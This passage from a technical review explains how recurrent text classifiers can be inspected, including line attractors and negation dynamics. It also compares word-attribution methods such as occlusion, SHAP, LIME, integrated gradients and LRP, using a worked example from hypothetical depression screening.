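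Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also tried the reverse order, training a hidden Markov model first and then adding a small LSTM to capture what it missed. With ten states and ten LSTM units, the hybrid is small enough for a person to inspect every state and unit. These responded to spaces, punctuation, vowels and the symbols that mark comments in code. The hybrid predicted slightly better than an LSTM of the same size on its own, but the advantage shrank as the LSTM grew.

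DeepSeer, a tool by Wang and colleagues, analyses whole classifiers. It compresses the hidden states that occur during training and groups them into 40 clusters. It then represents each text as a path through the clusters and lists the words and phrases typical of each cluster. The label at the end of the path matched the network's own label for 99% of test texts in a task on toxic comments, 97% in one on insincere questions and 85% in one on news topics. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because 92% of the training sentences in that task had the same label. If the paths agreed with a screening classifier 85% of the time, they would give a different label from the classifier's for 150 of every 1,000 people, and would therefore explain decisions the classifier did not make. Even where the labels match, the network may have reached its answer differently.

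The paths helped people find faults. Wang and colleagues asked 28 graduate students to explain five misclassified texts. Half the students used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a tool that scores words by fitting a simple model around one prediction. The DeepSeer group gave 4.3 reasonable explanations on average and the LIME group 1.9. One student saw that "football" had moved a text towards sports, but "UK" then moved it to a cluster for world news, where it stayed. A list of word scores cannot show that sequence. But the comparison may favour DeepSeer, because the researchers worked out the correct explanations partly by inspecting hidden states, which only DeepSeer displays.

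*NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the network itself, rather than imitating a finished one, so that the output layer receives the hidden states from all positions. The score for a class is then a sum with one term per position, and each term can be read directly. However, the term for the ninth position does not isolate the contribution of the ninth word, because the hidden state there also depends on the first eight. The design also has separate weights for every position, which suits measurements of fixed length better than text. On film reviews padded to 1,000 words, the redesigned GRU was 90.1% accurate and an ordinary GRU was 91.9% accurate.

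### A line along which evidence accumulates

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a much simpler description by studying the state as a whole. They trained four recurrent designs, including the LSTM and the GRU, to label reviews from Yelp and two film review collections as positive or negative. A state with 256 numbers is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and it moves with every word. They recorded these points for 1,000 test reviews and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. Before training, it took many more directions to reach that share, so the simplicity came from learning the task.

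They then looked for fixed points, which are states that the network leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. If $F$ is the network's update function, a fixed point satisfies $h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$. A computer can find such points by starting from states the network actually visits and adjusting $h$ to minimize

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h,0)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. For each design the search returned about 500 points. They lay along a curve whose main direction matched the output layer's weights, so a position on the curve corresponds to a sentiment score. This arrangement is called a line attractor, because the state settles onto the line and can rest anywhere along it. "Horrible" pushes the state towards the negative end and "amazing" towards the positive end, while neutral words leave it roughly where it was.

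Near a fixed point, the complicated update is close to a linear one:

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from the fixed point. The matrix $J^{\text{rec}}$ determines how much of that distance carries over to the next step, and $J^{\text{inp}}$ how far a word moves the state. In this approximation the effects of different words simply add up. A word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end contributes

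$$\sum_a \lambda_a^{k}\; r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x\right).$$

Each term of the sum is a mode, a pattern of activity across the units that fades at its own rate. The product in brackets is the size of the word's effect on that mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of the effect that remains at the end, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the effect moves the state. The effect fades exponentially, as it does with the forget gates, with a time constant of $|1/\ln|\lambda_a||$ words.

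In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, the slowest mode retains 84% of a change to the hidden state, while a mode with a constant of 100 retains 17%. The slowest mode points along the line of fixed points, so the network keeps a running total of sentiment along that line and loses most other information quickly. Even this mode would retain almost nothing of an opening remark by the end of a therapy session, although a network trained on sessions might learn slower modes.

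The linear description explains what the network mostly does but cannot replace it. It predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated, and over whole reviews the linear version classified much worse than the LSTM.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. The accuracies support this, because a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight per word and ignores order, does almost as well:

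| Reviews | Bag of words | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| IMDB (films) | 88.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment (films) | 79.7% | 80.1% | 80.3% |

Imperfect training may partly explain the IMDB result, since an LSTM in a follow-up study reached 91.6% on the same dataset, compared with 89.5% for word counts.

A network that only counted would score a client who has recovered almost the same as one who is hopeless now. Suppose "hopeless" pushes the state by 1 towards depression, no other word affects it, and the slowest mode retains 99.9% per word. In the client's sentence, "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March", six words follow "hopeless", so the final position is 0.994. In "Not last year, but since March, I felt hopeless", no words follow it, so the final position is 1.

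### How "not" changes the words after it

Besides counting words, a trained GRU uses word order to classify some Yelp reviews. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that shuffling the words in the reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model.

To see how, they first invented a small language. Its words had values from −2 to 2, one modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four. In a GRU trained to keep the running total, ordinary words moved the state along the line. The modifiers pushed it off the line, where the words that followed had a different effect.

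They then looked for the same behaviour in the GRU trained on Yelp. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the word changed $J^{\text{inp}}$, the network's sensitivity to whatever came next. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". Less obvious words such as "zero" and "two" also had large effects, probably because reviewers write "zero stars".

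The displacements from the line lay almost entirely in a plane, which accounted for 96.2% of their variance. Negating words pushed the state to one side of the plane and intensifying words pushed it to the other. The state then drifted back to the line, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the plane's component from the state at every step, the network stopped responding to negation and emphasis but still counted positive and negative words. Accuracy fell about as much as it had when the words were shuffled. This experiment is stronger evidence than a plot because it shows that the network depends on the plane.

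The finding was then used to improve the bag-of-words model. Each word kept its ordinary weight and gained extra weights that took effect after a modifier and faded over the next few words. Similar adjustments were added for words near the start and end of a review. These changes raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. The improved model can be written as a single equation, yet it closed about 90% of the accuracy gap between the original bag-of-words model and the GRU.

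The adjustments for position also came from the network. The GRU's learned starting state acted like the word "extremely" and strengthened the first words of a review. The last words counted for more too, because each word's effect on the score began large and took about 50 words to settle. Both effects were small. Of about 40,000 reviews, 68 fewer were classified correctly without the first effect and 20 fewer without the second. A screening network that learned the same adjustments would give slightly more weight to remarks at the start or end of a session, whatever their clinical importance.

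This mechanism does not cover the client's sentence, because "not" comes after "hopeless". In a network that reads forwards, "hopeless" has already moved the state by the time "not" appears, and "not" then changes the effect of "since March", which has little emotional weight. The network could still lower its score at "not" if it had learned to treat "not" itself as evidence of health, but this would be another form of counting. "I have not felt hopeless since March" is easier, because "not" comes two words before "hopeless" and about half of the displacement it causes still remains at that point.

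A BiLSTM can avoid this problem because its backward half reads "not" four words before "hopeless". If the displacement faded as it did in the Yelp GRU, between 21% and 39% of it would remain by the time the backward half reached "hopeless". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo predict that the backward half of such a network would show modifiers of this kind, but they studied only networks that read forwards.

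Their result also shows that the earlier plot of the state, which captured 90% of the variance, left out the part of the network that handles negation. The displacements caused by modifiers do not appear in the two main directions that the researchers used for the plot.

### Codes that linear methods miss

Fixed-point analysis worked on these networks because their behaviour was close to linear near the line. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, GRUs had to repeat up to nine symbols, each drawn from a set of 30. Linear methods fail on the smallest of these GRUs, which mark each symbol's position by the scale of its representation. The paper compares this code to the layers of an onion.

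A single number can illustrate such a code. If A is +1, B is −1, and the first, second and third symbols are multiplied by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and added, the sequence A, B, A becomes 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. The sign is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second is B, and adding 0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is A. No single threshold can identify the second symbol, because the values for sequences starting A, B (0.91 or 0.89) lie between those for sequences starting A, A (1.11 or 1.09) and B, A (−0.89 or −0.91).

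The study tested each candidate code by intervention. It altered the hidden state in a way that should replace certain symbols with others, then checked whether the network produced the altered sequence. The success rates varied with the number of units:

| Assumed code | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate linear subspace for each symbol's position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% |
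| A separate linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Layers of different scale | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% |

A researcher using only linear methods would have found nothing in the 64-unit network, although it repeated 97% of sequences perfectly. The layered method also worked on large networks that had linear codes. The study attributes this to their gates closing one after another, a pattern the method's scaling can imitate. Success with one method therefore does not rule out a different description of the same network.

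These results are compatible with the line attractor because the tasks require the state to hold different information. A sentiment classifier only has to output one number at the end and can discard the words. A network that repeats nine symbols has to preserve about 44 bits of information, including the order, and a small network has little capacity for this. The GRU also receives each symbol it has just produced as its next input while repeating a sequence, so it can subtract that layer and expose the next. Small GRUs that the researchers trained without this feedback used linear codes instead. A screening classifier gives a single answer and has no such feedback, so it is unlikely to use this particular code, though other non-linear codes remain possible.

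The study chose GRUs partly to prepare for work on state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba. It suspects that layered codes can also arise in them but did not test this. Their design makes some of the analysis easier. Within one layer of Mamba, the state follows

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where the layer computes $A_t$ and $B_t$ from its current input and not from the previous state. Once the inputs are known, the update is exactly linear in the state, so an analyst can calculate how long each part of the state lasts without approximating. But the GRU's way of handling negation cannot occur inside this equation, because what a word adds does not depend on where the state already is. Mamba has to combine "not" with a later word elsewhere, for example in the short filter that mixes neighbouring words before the update, or in the next layer. Someone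 who inspected only the states of one layer could miss it. The exact linearity also ends at the layer's output, since the operations between layers are non-linear.

### Whether a depression classifier would be this simple

Screening for depression resembles sentiment classification in some ways. A two-class classifier needs only one final number, and words such as "hopeless" are evidence of depression. Counting such words is an even more attractive strategy when the labels come from Reddit forums, because a few typical words may be enough to identify a forum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues think line attractors may arise in other tasks that require a network to accumulate information over long sequences.

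Other features of clinical text suggest a more complicated hidden state. A classifier that distinguishes several disorders has to keep more than one running total, because $k$ probabilities that sum to 1 have $k-1$ independent values. In a counselling transcript, the meaning of "hopeless" depends on whether the client or the therapist says it, whom it describes and when the feeling occurred. "Last year" can change the relevance of a whole account, whereas the effect of modifiers in the Yelp GRU faded within a few words.

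Some indirect evidence suggests that word counts capture less of the signal in therapy sessions than in Yelp reviews. The hierarchical model that Xezonaki and colleagues trained on therapy sessions far outperformed a classifier that used only word frequencies, while the best recurrent network on Yelp was only about two percentage points more accurate than a bag of words. However, the two studies measured performance differently, and the hierarchical model also had pre-trained word vectors, so word order may explain only part of its advantage.

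None of the inspection studies described here examined a classifier of clinical text, so they do not show which account fits one. Their methods would be easy to apply, because they need only the trained network and some texts. The quickest test is to shuffle the words of each transcript. If the predictions hardly change, the network is mostly counting words. If they do change, a researcher could look for fixed points, measure which words alter the effect of later ones, and check whether these include phrases like "used to" and "last year". Removing the displacements that these words cause in the hidden state would then show whether the predictions depend on them.

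A heat-map gives each word one score, which assumes that words contribute independently to the prediction. That assumption would be nearly true of a network that mostly counts words, so the heat-map would describe its prediction almost completely.

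## How the explanation methods work

A heat-map gives each word of a text one score, but different methods can give the same word scores with opposite signs. Each method described here explains a single prediction. Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan (2024), in *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media*, call such explanations local and explanations of a model's overall behaviour global. They also distinguish model-agnostic methods, which work on any trained model, from methods that suit only particular model designs.

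Suppose a model gives a depression score of 0 to an empty text, 0.1 to "not", 0.8 to "hopeless" and −0.3 to "not hopeless". These are scores before the softmax, so they can be negative. Even for this two-word text, explanation methods can give different values for how much each word contributed to the −0.3.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word, runs the model again and records the difference:

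$$R_t = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for the full text and $f(x_{\setminus t})$ is the score without word $t$. Removing "hopeless" leaves "not", so "hopeless" gets −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. Removing "not" leaves "hopeless", so "not" gets −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1.

The two occlusion scores add up to −1.5, but the model scores the words together at −0.3. Separately, the words score 0.1 and 0.8, for a total of 0.9. The interaction between them is the difference between −0.3 and 0.9, which is −1.2. Occlusion counts this interaction twice because it includes all of it in each word's score.

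*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied occlusion to sentiment classifiers, measuring how the log-probability of the correct label changed when a word was removed. A negative result meant that the model did better without the word. One such word was "shame" in a favourable film review, where it described a feeling the film evokes rather than a fault in the film. A client's description of a relative's despair could mislead a screening model in the same way.

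In the earlier example of a client who says "hopeless" three times, occlusion gives each mention almost no credit if any one of them is enough for the prediction. Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. In this example, that set would have to include all three mentions.

An analyst can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing its vector with zeros. The choice matters in an LSTM because a zero vector still takes up a time step, and the forget gate still multiplies the cell state at that step. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) chose zeros in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* because deletion had given worse results in an earlier study of grammatical agreement.

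Each run recomputes every gate, so occlusion needs no rule for dividing a product between a gate and its signal. But it assumes that the model gives sensible scores to texts with gaps, which may be unlike anything in its training data. It is also slow, since a session of 6,300 words needs 6,300 extra runs, or about 40 million word updates. Removing one turn at a time would take only 196 runs for an average session. Resta, Monreale and Bacciu used this kind of shortcut on physiological recordings in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals* (2021). They overwrote one window of the signal at a time with a constant and ranked the windows by how much the output changed.

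### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion measures a word's effect when all the other words are present. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect over every selection of the other words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on it. For a text of $M$ words, the value for word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

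where $S$ runs over all sets of words that leave out $i$.

With two words, each word's Shapley value is the average of its effect when added to an empty text and its effect when added to the other word. Adding "hopeless" to an empty text raises the score by 0.8, and adding it to "not" lowers the score by 0.4, so its Shapley value is +0.2. Adding "not" to an empty text raises the score by 0.1, and adding it to "hopeless" lowers the score by 1.1, so its value is −0.5. The two values add up to −0.3, the model's score for the full text, because each word receives half of the interaction between them.

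Occlusion gives "hopeless" −0.4 and the Shapley method gives it +0.2, for the same text and the same model. Neither result is a mistake, because the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how this client's score changes when the word is removed and the rest stays. The score would rise from −0.3 to 0.1, so "hopeless" lowers it here. The Shapley method divides −0.3 between the words by giving each credit for its average effect. Half of the average for "hopeless" comes from a text the client did not produce, the word on its own.

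Either result could mislead a clinician, who might think the network missed the negation if "hopeless" appears in the colour for depression, or that it treats hopelessness as a good sign if the word appears in the colour for health.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, an absent word gets a score of zero. Third, if a change to the model never lowers a word's effect, whichever other words are present, the word's score does not fall. The proof assumes some way of representing an absent word, and the scores depend on which one is chosen.

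When words are removed, SHAP uses the model's expected output given only the words that remain. This is hard to calculate, so Lundberg and Lee offer two optional simplifications. The first assumes that words are independent, so the software can fill the gap in "I felt … last year" with words from unrelated texts. The second assumes that the model is linear, so the gap can be filled with an average vector. Neither assumption holds for an LSTM that classifies text, because words in a sentence depend on each other and the LSTM is nonlinear.

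The number of selections doubles with each added word, from 512 for the nine-word sentence about hopelessness last year to more than $10^{18}$ for a 60-word text. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard, so software estimates the values from a sample of selections.

Descriptions of SHAP often mention averaging over orderings, meaning the orders in which the software reveals words to the model. Each word keeps its position in the text, so revealing "hopeless" before "not" still produces "not hopeless".

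### LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software makes several thousand copies of the text, each with randomly chosen words missing, and obtains the classifier's output for every copy. It then selects a limited number of words and chooses the weights $w$ in $g(z') = w_0 + w \cdot z'$ to minimize

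$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Each entry of $z'$ is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. The exponential gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance $D$. The fitted weights are the attributions.

In the two-word example only four copies are possible, and the result depends on how much each one counts:

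| Weight of full text, one-word texts, empty text | "hopeless" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.86 |
| 1, 0.5, close to 0 | −0.40 | −1.10 |

The first row matches the Shapley values and the last matches occlusion, so the sign for "hopeless" depends on a setting that a heat-map does not display. The linear model also fits badly. With equal weights, it is wrong by 0.3 on all four texts, an error as large as the score it should explain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate this error and show it to the user.

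Kernel SHAP, also by Lundberg and Lee, replaces LIME's similarity weights with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of words present. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. The regression then returns Shapley values, here +0.2 and −0.5.

LIME treats a text as a bag of words and removes every occurrence of a word together, which helps when a client repeats "hopeless". It causes trouble in "I'm not sleeping, but I'm not hopeless", where the two uses of "not" share one score. The classifier still recomputes its gates and processes the remaining words in sequence, but LIME's linear model has no variable for their positions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this type of limit with an example from images. If a model labels photographs as retro because of their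 sepia tone, no list of image patches can explain the label.

Random sampling adds some uncertainty because two runs can draw different copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. LIME runs the classifier once per copy. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 copies took under three seconds with a random forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes with a large image network.

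### Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector instead of its removal. To apply them to the example, let $a$ be the strength of "not" and $b$ the strength of "hopeless", from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The simplest function that reproduces all four scores is

$$f(a,b) = 0.1a + 0.8b - 1.2ab.$$

Saliency is the size of the gradient. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, define it as $|\partial S_c/\partial e|$, where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $e$ is an entry of the word's vector. A common way to get one number per word is to sum the squared gradients over all entries. For the full text, the gradient is 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1 for "not" and 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 for "hopeless", so the saliencies are 1.1 and 0.4. Because saliencies have no sign, they cannot show whether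 a word is evidence for or against depression.

Saliency assumes that the model is roughly linear near the text. Li and colleagues found a case where this fails. Their simple recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the saliency was concentrated on the second clause. The network confidently classified that clause as positive when it was given alone, so it must have relied on the first clause to classify the whole sentence.

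Gradient times input restores the sign by multiplying each gradient by the input value and adding up the results over the word's vector:

$$R_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

In the example this gives −1.1 and −0.4, the same as occlusion, because $f$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Like occlusion, it counts the interaction twice. In an LSTM the two methods generally differ because gates and tanh functions make the score nonlinear in each word.

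Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to cope with the flat parts of such curves. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, usually all zeros for text, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, averaging the gradient on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

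When both words are at strength $\alpha$, the gradient for "hopeless" is $0.8 - 1.2\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, this gradient falls steadily from 0.8 to −0.4, with an average of +0.2. The average for "not" is −0.5. These averages equal the Shapley values only because the example is so simple. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each.

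The integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and for the baseline. In the earlier example of a saturated unit, "hopeless" raised a cell value from 0 to 3, and the tanh turned it into 0.995. Gradient times input gives the word a score of only 0.03, whereas integrated gradients gives it the full 0.995.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. In the tanh case, 20 steps give 0.92 and 300 give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 steps and checking that the scores add up correctly, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, while saliency and gradient times input need only one of each in total.

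The baseline for integrated gradients is harder to choose for text than for images. A black image is a valid picture, but a sequence of zero vectors doesn't correspond to a sentence, and halving the vector for "hopeless" doesn't produce a meaningful word. The network's gates also change along the path from the baseline to the real text, so the average includes gate settings that never occur for the real text. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) experimented at length before getting reasonable scores from an LSTM. They settled on a row of full stops as the baseline, but numerical problems still made the output unusable for about 6% of their Yelp reviews.

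Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path by arguing that it is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Such results can rule out methods that break an axiom, but users still have to decide whether the axioms suit their purpose.

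All three methods process the words in their original order. The gradients pass back through every gate, so they fade over long texts and shrink where saturated gates have flat slopes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced earlier, passes the score for one class back through the network. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance. Where a unit $j$ adds up inputs $z_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added:

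$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

If a unit's value of 0.6 is the sum of 0.9 from one input and −0.3 from another, and its relevance is also 0.6, the inputs receive relevance of about 0.9 and −0.3. But contributions of 5.0 and −4.9 sum to only 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would turn into 50 and −49. The small constant $\epsilon$ limits this effect by absorbing some relevance. The bias terms absorb some too, so the word scores add up only approximately to the model's score. Relevance passes through a tanh or sigmoid unchanged.

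These rules do not cover the multiplication of a gate by a signal. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed the rule that appeared earlier as "All to the candidate". In its general form, it gives everything to the signal, meaning whatever the gate multiplies:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

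They argue that this still accounts for the gate. The gate's value determined how much of the signal got through, so it affects how much relevance reaches the product from above.

The rule can still assign zero to a word that affects the score through a gate. Suppose the only effect of "not" is to reduce the input gate at "hopeless" from 1 to 0.25, which shrinks the contribution of "hopeless" from 0.8 to 0.2. The rule gives "hopeless" 0.2 and "not" zero. Occlusion gives "not" −0.6, because removing it would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.8.

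In a real LSTM, "not" also affects the candidate through the hidden state and receives relevance by that route. Arras and colleagues saw this in a BiLSTM that classified film reviews. A negation counted towards the class "very negative" when followed by a word such as "funny", and against it when followed by "horrible". Relevance can therefore reflect context even though the gates receive none.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues also redesign the network to suit the method. One version fixes the forget gate at 1 and feeds the words only into the candidate, while the remaining gates depend only on the network's earlier outputs. Relevance then does not fade with distance and can reach a word only through the candidate. But the network can no longer forget, and Greff and colleagues found in their experiments that the forget gate was one of the two components that mattered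 most.

LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. It follows the words in text order, though it again outputs one score per word.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is a faster way to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee based it on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input and passes the difference back layer by layer. Deep SHAP uses an average input as the reference, calculates Shapley values for small components of the network, and chains them together. It needs one backward pass instead of thousands of runs, but the result equals the true Shapley values only if the words are independent and the model is linear.

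An LSTM's gates are a weak point for Deep SHAP because they multiply values. Arras and colleagues report in their comparison of methods that the designers of DeepLIFT, on which Deep SHAP is based, did not intend it for multiplicative connections. Shapley values for a single product are easy to calculate, but they depend on the reference. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.8 and a candidate of −0.5 gave a product of −0.40. With a reference of 0 for both, each receives −0.20. With a reference of 0.5 for the gate and 0 for the candidate, the gate receives −0.075 and the candidate −0.325. Anyone who applies Deep SHAP to an LSTM therefore needs to check which rule the software uses for products and which texts supply the reference.

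### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues developed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, and it can score a phrase as well as a word. The user chooses a phrase, and the method splits each hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone. The part $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. Applying the output layer's weights to $\beta_T$, the phrase's part of the final state, gives the phrase's score.

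To split a product, the method first writes the gate and the candidate as sums. Suppose the chosen phrase is the single word "not". Its input gate of 0.8 is the sum of 0.5 from the bias, 0.1 from "not" and 0.2 from earlier words, and its candidate of −0.5 is the sum of −0.4 from "not" and −0.1 from earlier words. The terms that involve only "not" and the bias add up to (0.5 + 0.1) × (−0.4) = −0.24, which goes into $\beta$. The other −0.16 goes into $\gamma$ because it involves earlier words. A word can therefore receive credit for its effect on a gate, which it cannot under the LRP rule.

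A sigmoid or tanh of a sum does not separate neatly into parts, so the method averages over the orders in which the parts could be added. For two parts,

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr],$$

which is a Shapley value for one tanh. There are never more than four parts, so the calculation is quick. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate undivided because splitting it brought no improvement. Arras and colleagues suggest that saturated gates can make the approximation inaccurate.

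In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, which Murdoch and colleagues regard as a failure. The occlusion score of −0.4 for "hopeless" suggests that a method may instead be correctly reporting that a word lowers the score in its context. Contextual decomposition is meant to measure what the word contributes without that context. In the two-word example, an ideal version would give "hopeless" 0.8, "not" 0.1 and the whole phrase −0.3.

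Each phrase needs its own pass through the network. A nine-word sentence contains 45 unbroken phrases, counting single words.

### Attention weights

A model with attention computes the weights $\alpha_i$ in the average $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ as part of making its prediction. They are an attractive explanation because they can be displayed as a heat-map without further computation. Using them this way assumes that a position with a large weight had a large effect on the prediction.

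Even in a simple case, the position with the largest attention weight may not contribute most to the score. Suppose the output layer, with weights $u$, applies directly to the attention-weighted average of the hidden states. Position $i$ then contributes $\alpha_i\,(u \cdot h_i)$ to the score. A position with an attention weight of 0.7 and a product $u \cdot h_i$ of 0.1 contributes 0.07. A position with an attention weight of 0.3 and a product of −2 contributes −0.6, so the heat-map highlights the less important position. Murdoch and colleagues also note that attention weights do not show which class a word supports.

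An attention weight also applies to a position in the text, and the hidden state at that position can carry information from other words. Sundararajan and colleagues note that in an LSTM with attention, a word can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March", "not" might change the hidden state at "March", and the attention weight would then appear on "March". The gates act before attention is applied, so the weights don't show what the gates did. Any information about word order is in the hidden states, which the heat-map does not show. Researchers disagree about how much the weights can explain.

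### Why one score per word cannot express order

Two hypothetical models score text for signs of relapse. The first gives a score of 1 if "recovered" comes before "relapsed", and 0 otherwise. The second gives 1 if both words occur in any order, and 0 otherwise. Both models give "I recovered, then relapsed" a score of 1, and removing either word reduces both scores to 0.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP (when it leaves out absent words) only compare versions of the text with words missing. The two models give identical outputs for all of these versions, so each method must explain both identically. For instance, each word has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both models. But the models give different outputs for "I relapsed, then recovered", whose writer is probably doing better.

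Gradients and LRP use the network's internal values, so they might give the two models different scores. But a reader who sees a score of 0.6 for one word and 0.4 for the other still cannot tell whether the order of the words mattered.

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs by hand so that they check for letters in a certain order, such as an "a" anywhere before a "b". For the input "aacb", the network for this pattern outputs yes. Occlusion gives each "a" a score of zero, because the output is still yes when only that "a" is removed. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the Shapley values are 1/6 for each "a" and 2/3 for "b". These values do not show that an "a" has to come before the "b".

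An interaction score adds part of the missing information. For words A and B it is

$$I_{AB} = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing),$$

which is −1.2 for "not hopeless". It shows that the words do not act independently. But it is 1 for both of the relapse models, so it does not reveal order either. For that, the analyst has to swap the words and run the model again. The score falls from 1 to 0 in the first model and stays at 1 in the second.

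Phrase scores allow a similar comparison, since an analyst can score a phrase with its words in both orders. They work best for neighbouring words, such as "used to be". For distant words, the analyst has to search over pairs, and there are 36 pairs in a nine-word sentence and nearly 20 million in a 6,300-word session. Swapping words can also produce sentences that no one would say, and the model's response to those may mean little.

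### Prediction trajectories

The model's predictions after each word or turn show the effect of order directly. The analyst gives the model the first segment, then the first two, and so on, and plots the results. The earlier readings for the client's sentence, 0.80 after "hopeless" and 0.31 at the end, are two points on such a plot. For "Not last year, but since March, I felt hopeless", the probability might stay low until the last word and then jump. The two plots would look different even if a heat-map coloured the words the same way.

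The change at segment $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = f(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and the changes add up to the difference between the final score and the score for an empty text. For "not hopeless" the score goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to −0.3, so "not" gets +0.1 and "hopeless" gets −0.4. A Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the words, while a trajectory uses only the order in which the client said them.

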